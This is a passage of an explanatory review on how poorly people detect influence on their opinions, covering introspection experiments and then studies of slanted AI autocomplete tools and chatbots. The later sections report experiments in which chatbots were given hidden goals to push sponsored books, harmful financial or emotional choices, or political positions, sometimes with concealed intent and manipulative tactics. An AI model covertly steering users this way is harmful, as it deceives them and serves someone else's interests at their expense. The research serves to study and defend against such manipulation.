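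One of their experiments took place in a shop and was presented as a consumer survey. The researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passers-by which pair was of the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned the position of the stockings. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have had an effect, almost everyone denied it.

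Position affected people's choices on average, so at least some of those denials were wrong. But if people would otherwise have chosen each pair equally often, 13 of the 52 would have picked the right-hand pair anyway and could truthfully deny that its position had influenced them.

How wrong people were also depends on what they were denying. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that shoppers may look from left to right and wait to choose until they have seen everything. If so, the direct cause was the order in which people looked, and someone who denied that position mattered was wrong only about the arrangement that produced that order. The order may also have made the last pair feel smoother, in which case "it felt smoother" was a true report of the person's experience. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reassessment of the experiment, argues that people who cite it as evidence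 against introspection have misidentified what introspection is supposed to reveal. A person can know what she felt and thought while choosing without knowing what caused those feelings.

Other critics made a more damaging complaint, that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report. Without a definition, a defender can reclassify any accurate report as being about something other than a mental process. The critics also reanalysed an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows that had been used to support the argument. Participants read about a job applicant, judged her, and rated how much each fact about her had affected their judgement. Nisbett and Bellows found these ratings mostly inaccurate. The critics said that the original analysis used the wrong statistical tests and that a better one showed clear evidence that people had some access to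 their reasons. They recommended asking when people have such access instead of whether they have it at all.

Nisbett and Wilson expected people's reports to be accurate when the real cause is noticeable and is the kind of thing people believe has such effects. For example, someone who turns down a flat because of the rent will correctly name the rent. Their account also predicts that people will overlook real causes that seem implausible, such as the position of a pair of stockings, and credit plausible causes that had no effect.

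*Thinking About Thinking* (2026) reviews 108 studies with decisions about refugee status in mind. It finds that people are rarely completely unaware of how they reach their judgements, but their understanding is often incomplete or inaccurate.

### The introspection illusion

People who cannot see what caused their judgement often take the absence of any felt influence as evidence that there was none. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004), in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, call this mistake the introspection illusion. When people wonder whether they have been biased, they look inward and find sound reasons for what they concluded. But they would find the same reasons if a bias had helped to select them. They trust other people's introspection less, and judge others' motives more by their actions. This is one explanation for the bias blind spot in the surveys, and it doesn't assume that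 people are vain.

*How We See Ourselves and How We See Others* (Pronin, 2008) describes an experiment in which Californians decided how they would vote on invented ballot measures after learning the political parties' positions. They tended to adopt their own party's positions but did not think they were following the party, although observers could see that they were. When the voters looked for signs of conformity in their thoughts, they found arguments about the measures. These arguments did not reveal the party's influence because its endorsement had affected how the voters understood the measures. For example, a labour measure seemed friendlier to workers once a voter knew that Democrats supported it, so the voter could sincerely support it for the workers' sake.

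The observers could have gotten this right just by relying on the common belief that people follow their party, which happened to be true here. In an experiment where party loyalty had no effect, observers who relied on that belief would have been wrong and the voters right. Researchers would need both kinds of cases to compare the two groups' accuracy fairly.

People who are confident of their own objectivity may even be more biased. In another experiment that Pronin reviews, people considered a man and a woman for the job of police chief and judged whether it was more important to be streetwise or formally educated. They gave more weight to whichever quality the researchers had assigned to the man. The more objective people believed they had been, the more they favoured him. This is a reason not to use people's confidence to decide whose self-reports to trust, though it comes from a single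 experiment on one kind of bias.

### Defending an answer one never gave

The experiments described so far can't show how often people invent their explanations, because nobody knows for certain what the true reasons were. In the early 2000s, a group at Lund University in Sweden avoided this problem by asking people to explain choices they had not made. The researchers showed participants pairs of photographed faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials, they used sleight of hand to give the participant the rejected photograph, then asked for an explanation of the choice. Many participants didn't notice the switch and gave reasons for preferring the face they had turned down. The researchers named this *choice blindness*. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) compared the reasons people gave for real choices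 with those they gave for switched ones and found very few differences in the wording.

Because people may care little about a stranger's face, the group went on to test moral and political opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave people a paper survey about moral questions then in the news. After people had marked how far they agreed with each statement, a hidden mechanism in the paper reversed the meaning of two statements. When the researchers asked participants to read the statements aloud and explain their answers, 69 percent missed at least one reversal, and many argued fluently for the opposite of their original answer.

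For *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues asked people before Sweden's 2010 general election how they would vote, and surveyed them on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. The researchers secretly replaced some of the participants' answers so that their overall score matched the opposing coalition. They then asked the participants to explain the altered answers, added up the score, and asked again how they would vote.

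Participants detected no more than 22 percent of the altered answers, and 92 percent of them accepted the altered total. Afterwards, as many as 48 percent were willing to consider switching coalitions, whereas ordinary polls had found at most 10 percent of voters open to a switch.

Participants who were willing to consider a switch a minute after a surprising result would not necessarily have voted differently, and some may have noticed a change but been too polite to mention it. It was also reasonable to trust the record. If a sheet in your own handwriting shows that you favour a higher petrol tax, you probably ticked the box yourself, perhaps carelessly, and very few people would suspect a psychologist of forging it.

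Later experiments tested whether altering people's answers has a lasting effect on their views. In *False beliefs and confabulation can lead to lasting changes in political attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues altered some of the answers that 140 people gave about political issues. Half the participants only had to confirm their answers, while the others also had to give arguments for them. Participants corrected about half of the alterations. When they rated the same issues again a week later, both groups had moved towards the altered answers, and those who had given arguments had moved considerably further. The researchers found the same in a second experiment with 232 people.

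However, accepting a false record doesn't always change what people think. In a second experiment on persuasive texts, Wolfe and colleagues told some participants that their earlier belief about gun control had been the opposite of what it really was. Eighty percent accepted this, yet it had no effect on the beliefs they then reported. The participants had also read a text on the subject, which may have mattered more to them than a single remembered rating. The difference between these results and the Swedish ones fits the Swedish finding that producing arguments adds to the effect. But Swedish participants who only confirmed their answers shifted too, so producing arguments cannot be the whole explanation.

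Detection rates vary between studies, from about a fifth of alterations in the election experiment to over half in some later ones. Researchers have had limited success in predicting who will notice. In the 2018 experiments, people who did better on a test of analytical thinking made more corrections, but people who were more involved in politics did not. Strandberg, Hall and colleagues (2019), in *Correction of manipulated responses in the choice blindness paradigm*, measured how extreme, important and firmly held each opinion was, along with several personality traits. Only extremity predicted correction. People were much less likely to notice a reversed opinion when their original answer was near the middle of the scale than when it was near either end. Political party makes little difference, at least in the United States, where *Depolarizing American voters* (2020) found Democrats and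 Republicans equally susceptible.

### What should carry over to assistants

The memory error seems the most likely to carry over to conversations with an AI assistant, because it does not depend on what changed someone's mind. A person who works out her old opinion from her present one will miss a shift whether it came from an article, a friend or a chatbot. In the fossil fuel and Diana experiments, people recalled their earlier views straight after reading, so a short conversation is long enough for the error to appear.

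Most assistants save past conversations, which might keep users from misremembering their earlier opinions. A user who began with "I think banning cars is a terrible idea" can scroll up and read it. That helps only if she stated a view, and many people just ask a question. It also helps less when the assistant agrees with her, because she would correctly remember opposing the ban, and the only change to notice would be that she had become more certain. The older experiments provide little evidence on this, since nearly all of them tried to move people away from their starting opinion. Wolfe and Williams did give some students a text that supported their beliefs, but those beliefs were already firm and had little room on the scale to become firmer.

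Nisbett and Wilson's account makes a less definite prediction, because the prediction depends on what users believe about assistants. Someone who thinks of an assistant as a reference book may doubt that it could persuade her of anything and so overlook its influence, while someone who has read about manipulative chatbots may blame one for a change that had another cause. An assistant is also far more noticeable than the position of a pair of stockings, so users should find it easier to recognize as an influence. But they may still miss the features of its answer that influenced them, such as which consideration it listed first or which option it left out.

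The Californian voters are a closer parallel. An assistant that describes a policy as protecting small shops can change what a user thinks the policy is. When she later examines her reasons, she will find a sincere concern for small shops. But unlike a party label, a conversation often supplies facts and arguments that people can trace. A user who first learns from an assistant that a similar ban reduced traffic in another city may well remember where she learned it.

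Choice blindness is the hardest of these findings to extend to AI assistants. Assistants do restate what users have said, summarize their positions and write in their voice, so a user could accept a slightly wrong version of her own opinion and then defend it. The Swedish results suggest that this would matter most for moderate opinions and when she has to argue for the altered version. But the researchers carefully hid their alterations, and participants had no reason to suspect that the record of their answers was false. A user can usually see what she typed a few lines above, and she knows that the assistant wrote the summary, which gives her a reason to check it.

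## Experiments with writing assistants and biased algorithms

A writing assistant that completes sentences puts its words inside the user's own text, which makes it harder to tell whose opinion they express than when a chatbot writes a separate summary of the user's opinion. Researchers have tested these assistants by deliberately biasing their suggestions, measuring whether users' opinions change, and asking users what they noticed.

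### An autocomplete tool with one opinion

In the first large test, Jakesch and colleagues asked participants whether social media is good for society. Participants wrote a reply of at least five sentences on a page that looked like the discussion site Reddit. Of the 1,506 participants, 507 wrote alone, 508 had an assistant that favoured social media, and 491 had one that criticized it. About a second and a half after a user stopped typing, the assistant suggested a continuation, which appeared in grey, letter by letter. The user could accept it word by word, request another, or keep typing.

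A language model tends to continue in whatever direction the text is already going, so the researchers inserted a hidden instruction before the user's latest sentence, telling the model which side to argue. Independent raters judged that 86 percent of the full sentences it suggested supported the intended side, compared with 62 percent of the suggestions that finished a sentence the user had begun.

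The odds that a sentence in a post argued for the assistant's side were about twice as high among people who used an assistant as in the control group. Convenience explains some of this, since people who finished in under 160 seconds differed most from the controls. But posts by people who spent four to six minutes also leaned towards the assistant's view, and on average users wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggested words.

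In the survey after the task, the opinions of people who used the two assistants differed from the control group's by about a fifth of a standard deviation, compared with half a standard deviation for the posts. Only about 14 percent of participants guessed that the study might concern the assistant's effect on opinions, so probably few were trying to give the researchers the result they wanted.

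Most users thought well of the assistant. Among those who shared its view, 84 percent said it was knowledgeable and had expertise. Only 15 percent of those who disagreed with it said it lacked these qualities, and more than half called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

The questions were too coarse to show exactly what users had missed. "Reasonable and balanced" combines two judgments, and a list of sound arguments for one side is reasonable without being balanced. The researchers also relied on users' recollections of their own opinions to classify them as sharing or opposing the assistant's view, but the assistant had already affected those recollections. A user who was persuaded by the assistant and then recalled having agreed all along would count as sharing its view. The "opposed" group may therefore have excluded some of the people the assistant influenced most, which would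 help explain why so few in that group reported an influence.

### More topics, and warnings that failed

In March 2026, *Science Advances* published a larger follow-up led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and involving several of the same researchers. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which people wrote short essays with or without a slanted autocomplete tool.

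| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,485 | 1,097 |
| Topic | Standardized testing in education | The death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms, or fracking |
| Model | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Opinions measured | After writing | Weeks before writing, and again after |
| Extra conditions | A fixed list of the AI's arguments | A warning before writing, or a debriefing after |

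In one example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the tool suggested that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes experiments in which participants rated their opinions from 1 (no) to 5 (yes), with 3 meaning "not sure". In the first experiment, users ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's side than the control group. In the second, users moved towards the assistant's side from the opinions they had given weeks earlier, while the control group did not move. Collecting the first ratings so early meant that the researchers did not have to rely on participants' memories and that participants were less likely to feel committed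 to those ratings.

To test whether the suggestions changed opinions simply by telling people things they did not know, the researchers had one group in the first experiment read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing. The list moved opinions less than the autocomplete tool did, so information alone does not seem to account for the whole effect. The researchers attribute part of the difference to users working the slanted views into their own essays. But the autocomplete suggestions also came later than the list and fitted what each person was writing, and either of these could have made them more persuasive.

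About 30 percent of users accepted no suggested words. Dolan reports that opinions shifted in this group too, which would mean that suggestions can influence people who read but reject them. Williams-Ceci made a slightly weaker claim to him, that attitudes shifted "even including" these participants. The average could shift with them included even if their own attitudes did not change.

Roughly three quarters of users said the suggestions were reasonable and balanced, and most disagreed that the assistant had influenced their thinking or arguments. As in the social media experiment, most users could be right to deny any influence, because the average shift of nearly half a point could come from fewer than half of them moving one point each. Their answers about balance are harder to defend, because the researchers had designed the suggestions to be slanted.

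The second experiment suggests that knowing about an assistant's bias may not protect users from it. Some participants learned that the assistant was biased before they wrote, and others learned it immediately afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift in their views. "Nothing helped," the Cornell researcher Mor Naaman told Scientific American in *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. Williams-Ceci was surprised, because similar warnings have had some success against misinformation.

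One possible reason is that people can't learn from a general warning how to correct for the bias. A user who knows that an assistant is biased against fracking still doesn't know how far its suggestions have moved her. She may correct too little and keep some of the influence, or correct so much that she moves away from a view she might have reached anyway. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning has to appear alongside the biased suggestion. In other experiments, live alerts have reduced an assistant's influence.

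In all of these studies, the researchers chose a side and told the model to argue for it. Most writing tools have weaker and less consistent leanings, which would probably change people's views less in one sitting but might be harder to notice. Each participant also used the assistant only once, whereas many people use one in their email program every day. Repeated use could strengthen the influence, or it could help people recognize patterns in the tool's suggestions.

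### Reported and measured influence in the dots task

In both autocomplete studies, each participant used at most one assistant, so neither study can show whether people report more influence when they are influenced more. Glickman and Sharot had each of 120 participants work with three algorithms and then rate the influence of each one.

Participants judged 30 one-second displays of moving dots on their own and 30 with each algorithm. One algorithm was accurate, one was biased and overstated the percentage, and one was noisy. The noisy algorithm's answers were too high about as often as they were too low, and its average error was about the same size as the biased algorithm's. After giving their own estimate, participants decided how much weight the algorithm's answer should have in a joint answer. They saw the algorithm's answer only after making that decision.

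Participants' average overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 percentage points when they worked with the biased algorithm. When they worked with the accurate one, the average size of their errors fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. We can't compare these changes directly, because the first measure tracks errors in one direction and the second tracks the size of errors in either direction. Glickman and Sharot therefore put them on a common scale in two ways.

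The first method measures how much an algorithm stood out for each person. Suppose someone's rightward lean grew by 4 points with the biased algorithm and by 1 point with each of the others. The biased algorithm's figure is 2 points, or 1.15 standard deviations, above the average of the three, so its score is 1.15. The researchers calculated the accurate algorithm's score the same way, using improvements in accuracy. The two algorithms' scores were almost identical on average (d = −0.01). However, the biased algorithm would also score 1.15 if the person's lean grew by only 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 points, so this method largely ignores how big the changes were.

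The second method divides each change by the person's starting level of bias or error. The estimated difference between the algorithms was again close to zero, but very imprecise. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from −1.44 to 1.90, where 1 is a change as large as the starting level. The interval may be this wide because many people started with almost no bias, and dividing by a number close to zero gives extreme results. "Equal influence" therefore means that the researchers found no difference, though the scales they used could have missed one.

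At the end, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much each algorithm had influenced their responses. They rated the accurate algorithm's influence about one point higher than the biased one's (d = 0.57). This might be a failure of self-knowledge, but participants could also have taken "your responses" to include the joint answers. Anyone who deliberately gave the accurate algorithm more weight in the joint answers could truthfully say that it had influenced them more.

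Comparing the ratings of the biased and noisy algorithms is in some ways more informative, because it needs no common scale. The biased algorithm made people lean to the right and the noisy one did not, yet people rated their influence similarly. The biased algorithm's rating may have been slightly higher, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Participants seem to have noticed that both algorithms were often wrong and concluded that neither had affected them much.

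In a follow-up, 50 people worked with only the biased algorithm for five blocks of trials, and their bias grew by about one percentage point per block. This is some evidence that the effect grows with repeated exposure, at least within one session. But people have no prior opinions about a cloud of dots, and they may resist more when an algorithm contradicts something they care about.

### Why co-writing does not feel like persuasion

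For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues interviewed 19 people immediately after they wrote about social media with a slanted assistant. The interviewers replayed each session on screen and paused it to ask what the writer had been thinking. They also analysed 1,291 of the sessions that Jakesch and colleagues recorded.

Many of the writers said that when they paused to work out what to say next, a suggestion appeared and they began judging it instead. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading," one said. They stopped asking themselves what they thought and asked whether they agreed with the suggestion, which was easy to say yes to. Some accepted sentences they would not have written themselves, because nothing in them contradicted their beliefs. They then shortened the sentences or added examples from their own lives, but usually kept the main idea.

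One writer had planned to focus on the benefits of social media but kept accepting critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". Another denied being influenced, explaining that "in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions". A third noticed that the essay was no longer neutral but was comfortable with this because they could have undone any change.

All three controlled which sentences stayed in their essays, but not which ideas the assistant offered. Someone who reads ten true statements about the harms of social media and none about its benefits can agree with every one and still write a one-sided essay. When she asks herself whether she was pressured, she will correctly remember that she wasn't. Writers can also be happy with text that misrepresents their opinions to readers, a problem that *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026)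 examines.

The recorded sessions suggest that people also used the assistant's ideas in text they wrote themselves. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic, such as addiction or loneliness, was associated with four times the odds of that topic appearing in the essay. For text that users typed entirely themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. Part of this association probably arose because the assistant continued what users had already written, so someone who had begun a sentence about addiction would get suggestions about addiction. Comparing the groups avoids most of this problem, because each person's assistant was assigned at random. Users of the critical assistant wrote more about harms than the control group did, and users of the favourable one wrote more about benefits.

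Bhat and colleagues connect this to research on self-persuasion, which finds that arguments people produce or develop themselves persuade them more than arguments they hear from others. A writer who accepts a suggested sentence about loneliness and adds a story about her cousin has helped make the argument. Williams-Ceci and colleagues list three more specific explanations. People may deliberately adjust the opinion they report to match what they wrote, they may infer their opinion from their own essay, or the arguments they have just used may come to mind more easily. People would probably notice only the first of these, and neither team can tell from its experiments which explanation is correct.

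Some writers do notice the assistant's influence. One interviewee said that a suggestion had "kinda convinced" them that the drawbacks of social media outweighed the benefits, although watching the replay may have helped them to see this. In *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022), an earlier study of film reviews, a writer who had mildly liked a film said that constant negative suggestions had made their review harsher. Another writer, who already disliked the film, saw no bias in the same kind of suggestions and assumed that "the system knew [the movie] was bad".

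### Forgetting whose idea it was

Even people who know at the time which ideas came from an assistant may lose track later. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people to suggest solutions to practical problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans. Participants came up with half of their ideas alone and took the other half from a chatbot. They then wrote a sentence explaining each idea, with the chatbot's help for half of the sentences. About a week later, they saw their sentences mixed with unfamiliar ones. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether the idea behind it had been their own.

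| Source of the idea | Sentence written | Idea's source recalled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | alone | 92% |
| Chatbot | alone | 38% |
| Participant | with the chatbot | 64% |
| Chatbot | with the chatbot | 79% |

When people had explained a chatbot's idea in their own words, they later claimed it as their own in 62 percent of cases, whereas guessing would be wrong only about half the time. They are unlikely to have been confused about the source when they first used these ideas, because they could enter them only by pasting them from the chatbot.

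When the idea was theirs and the chatbot had helped with the sentence, people credited the chatbot with the idea 36 percent of the time. Vanity would explain why people claimed the chatbot's ideas, but not this error. A better explanation is that they inferred the source of the idea from the sentence. The test showed them the sentence and not the original idea, so a sentence that sounded like their own writing suggested that the idea was theirs too. This fits the standard theory of source memory, in which people judge where a memory came from by its features, such as how much effort they remember making. Earlier studies of brainstorming had found that people unknowingly claim other people's ideas.

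Participants were also too confident, overestimating their accuracy by 12 percent for ideas and 6 percent for sentences. If the same happens with opinions, a user who rewords an assistant's argument may later mistake it for her own. That would make the argument harder to trace than a fact she remembers looking up. But the experiment used problems chosen to avoid strong feelings, and people may better remember where a political argument came from, especially if they resisted it at first.

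Naaman told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before asking an AI for help, so he knows the idea began with him. This should work if he keeps the notes. The participants who also started with their own idea and then wrote about it with the chatbot, but had no notes, were wrong about the source more than a third of the time.

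## Experiments with chatbots that steer the user

A chatbot *steers* a user when it pushes them, openly or covertly, towards a goal that someone else has set, for example by recommending products whose sellers have paid for promotion. In experiments on steering, the researchers choose the goal, so they know which way the chatbot pushed and can compare that with what users noticed.

### A shopping assistant with favourites

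Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Participants expected to receive the book they chose afterwards. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so these were no better or worse on average than the rest. Someone who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

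Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The others told one of four versions of a chatbot what they liked, and it recommended books. The first version put sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. The second had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. The third had the same instructions, but participants read a warning beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label on those books. The fourth had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

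| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuading chatbot that hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or promotion, and those who had then named the books they thought the system favoured. Each person's detection score was the share of those books that were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero. With the persuading chatbot, 22.3 percent of people reported bias, and on average 80.1 percent of the books they named were sponsored, so the average score was 17.9 percent (0.223 × 0.801). The score was low because most people reported no bias, although those who did usually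 named the right books.

The persuasive chatbot raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 34.4 percentage points compared with the chatbot that only put those books first, so at least 34 in every 100 people must have chosen differently because of the persuasion. Even if all of the 22.3 percent who reported bias were among them, that leaves 12 in 100 who were influenced and noticed no bias. The true number is probably higher, because some of those who noticed the promotion presumably resisted it.

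This is stronger evidence than the writing experiments provided, where most people who denied an influence could have been right. But these shoppers made a different mistake, because they missed that the chatbot was recommending books for someone else's benefit. People who ask for a recommendation and follow it usually know that it affected their choice.

The same calculation is inconclusive for the chatbot that hid its intent. That chatbot raised sponsored choices by about 14 percentage points, and 14.6 percent of its users reported bias, so everyone it influenced could have noticed. That is unlikely, because about a tenth of people also reported bias with the chatbot that described every book neutrally. Hiding the intent reduced reports of bias almost to the neutral chatbot's level, but it also made the chatbot less persuasive.

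How the models persuaded people may partly explain the low rate of detection. They wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about another book, and often described the alternatives flatly or with caveats. Playing down the alternatives was more closely associated with people choosing a sponsored book than praise for the sponsored book was, but the models praised nearly all the sponsored books, which left little variation to test. Readers can recognize gushing praise, but they would have to know something about a rival book to notice that its description was unfairly dull.

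Salvi and colleagues also tested whether people regretted their choices. Participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead, and between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no reliable differences between the groups. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, which is roughly one in eight of those who had first kept it. In the search page group, it fell by only 1.2 points, which could be due to chance.

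Salvi and colleagues think this shows the chatbot had created real interest in the books. But some people may have stuck with their first decision, and they had little reason to feel cheated, since a sponsored novel was as likely to be good as any other. People might react differently if they learned that a chatbot had steered them towards a worse loan or medicine.

### Knowing about the bias

The warning and labels made little difference. The drop from 61.2 to 55.5 percent could be due to chance, but the margin of error also allows a drop of 15 points, over two fifths of the persuasion's effect. The labelled version ran two weeks after the unlabelled one, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

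The detection score reached only 35.1 percent even when the screen marked every sponsored book. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments. Some may also have taken "bias" to mean hidden favouritism and answered "no" because this chatbot had been open about its favouritism.

In an experiment on politics, far more people noticed the bias. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 299 American Democrats and Republicans talk to either a neutral chatbot or one with hidden instructions to be liberal or conservative. In random order, participants discussed little-known political topics and played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. People mostly moved towards the biased chatbot's side, even when it opposed their party. For example,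 Democrats who consulted the conservative chatbot cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised the veterans' share by 5.5.

Afterwards, 54 percent of those who had used a biased chatbot said it was probably or definitely biased. The researchers found no significant difference between its influence on these people and its influence on the rest. This suggests that noticing a bias doesn't protect people from it, but the evidence is weak because only about 100 people noticed, which is too few to reveal a modest difference.

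Noticing the bias also wasn't randomly assigned. If the chatbot was more one-sided in some conversations than in others, those conversations would probably be both more persuasive and easier to recognize as biased. The people who noticed could then end up just as influenced as everyone else, even if noticing helped them resist. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

Researchers can avoid the second problem by randomly choosing who learns about the bias. The autocomplete experiments randomly chose who received warnings, and the warnings had no effect, but two experiments with chatbots got different results.

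In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT tried to talk 2,144 Americans out of an economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points among people who had read no warning and by 0.86 points, or 28 percent less, among those who had first read that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The warned participants also argued more and rated the chatbot as less persuasive, which matched its smaller effect on their beliefs. But the chatbot was arguing for the view most economists hold, so the warning made it less effective at correcting a mistaken belief.

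The second experiment, reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), tested what people need to be told. In it, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy.

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| A label identifying the chatbot as AI | 13.1 |
| The label and the chatbot's actual instructions | 6.3 |

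The AI label gave people no new information, since at least 98 percent in every group knew they were talking to an AI. People who read the chatbot's instructions learned which position it would defend, what method it would use, and that it was supposed to hide its aim. They were more aware afterwards that someone had tried to persuade them, and their views shifted about half as much.

The shoppers in Salvi and colleagues' experiment got a vaguer warning, which may be why it had less effect. People may also guard their political views more carefully than their choice of a novel. But even people who could see the chatbot's instructions moved by 6.3 points on average. Noticing an attempt at persuasion is therefore different from resisting it, and *AI Watchdog* (2026), a test of live alerts, measured the two separately.

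### Harmful advice that seemed helpful

Whether people notice steering matters more when following the advice would hurt them. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people imaginary financial or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying a product far beyond one's needs or responding to a conflict by blaming oneself. Participants rated the options before and after talking to one of three chatbots. One was neutral, one had a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, and one had a hidden goal and a set of psychological tactics for achieving it.

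| | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Financial problems** | | | |
| Switched to a harmful option (share of decisions) | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Found the chatbot helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Mentioned an ulterior motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| **Emotional problems** | | | |
| Switched to a harmful option (share of decisions) | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
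| Found the chatbot helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Mentioned an ulterior motive | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different rates of harmful switching for financial problems, 35.8 percent for the neutral chatbot and 62.3 percent for the one with only a hidden goal, but the gap is large in both sets of figures.

For emotional problems, the hidden goal more than tripled the rate of harmful switches, but the share of people who found the chatbot helpful hardly changed. A developer who saw only those ratings would have no reason to think one chatbot gave worse advice. For financial problems, the ratings did fall, but about four fifths of the people using the worst-rated chatbot still called it helpful.

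The researchers did not ask about ulterior motives, so the figures count only people who raised the subject themselves. Others may have been suspicious without saying so. Adding tactics did not increase harmful switches, but among people with financial problems, about 11 of 40 mentioned a motive with the added tactics, compared with about 5 of 40 without them. A difference this small could easily be chance. If it is real, the tactics made the steering more obvious without making it more effective.

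Since the problems were imaginary, nobody experienced the consequences of a bad decision. A real customer who buys an unsuitable product may find out when it arrives and then rate the chatbot differently. The consequences of emotional advice are often harder to trace. Someone who follows a chatbot's suggestion to avoid a friend may never learn how a conversation with that friend would have gone.

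### Manipulative tactics and their effects

If people can't feel an influence directly, perhaps they could learn to spot warning signs such as guilt trips and false urgency. This would work only if the signs appeared mainly when people were being influenced.

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested this with 1,035 people who asked a chatbot for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. Some of the chatbots had a hidden aim, either harmful or benign. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers then had the language model GPT-4o check the conversations for manipulation and deception, using detection methods from earlier studies.

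Whether the chatbot used manipulative tactics had almost no correlation with how far people's beliefs moved. Of all the measures, only a general rating of the chatbot's persuasiveness correlated reliably with belief change, and the correlation was weak (0.137, where 1 would mean that the two rankings agreed perfectly). When the researchers asked language models to predict each person's new rating directly, the correlation with the actual change rose to between 0.38 and 0.46. But the best model was still off by about 14 points on average, compared with about 16 for predicting that nobody would change.

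These weak correlations don't prove that the tactics had no effect. The researchers compared the tactics with each person's total change, which includes changes that would have happened with a neutral chatbot and small differences in where people put the slider. This noise weakens any correlation. Also, GPT-4o looked for the tactics, and people might look for different signs. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses a similar design to test an interface that points out manipulation to users.

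A larger study from Google DeepMind, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), compared tactics and effects in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked to a version of the model Gemini 3 Pro with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Others talked to a version with a hidden goal but no such instructions, and a control group read cards that argued for one side.

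In conversations about public policy, 30.3 percent of the first version's replies contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8 percent of the second version's. Yet the two versions were about equally effective at changing people's views on policy, and both were more effective than the cards. In the experiments on investing and health, telling the model to manipulate people made it more effective on some measures.

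Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs. They may put people off, or the model may have used them when someone was already resisting. Other tactics, such as disparaging a group of people, were associated with more change. Someone who watches only for guilt trips could therefore focus her suspicion on conversations that have relatively little influence on her.

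Facts may be more persuasive than any of these tactics. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested eight ways of instructing models to change people's political opinions in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which reports experiments with 76,977 British adults. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions 27 percent more than only telling it to be as persuasive as possible. A user might well experience this as learning about a subject rather than as an attempt to change her mind.

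### When average reports are informative

If facts are what change people's minds, how much people say they learned might show how persuasive a chatbot was. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Some of the researchers were at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI. Chatbots tried to persuade people to support and sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. Afterwards, participants rated how much new information they had learned, from 0 to 100.

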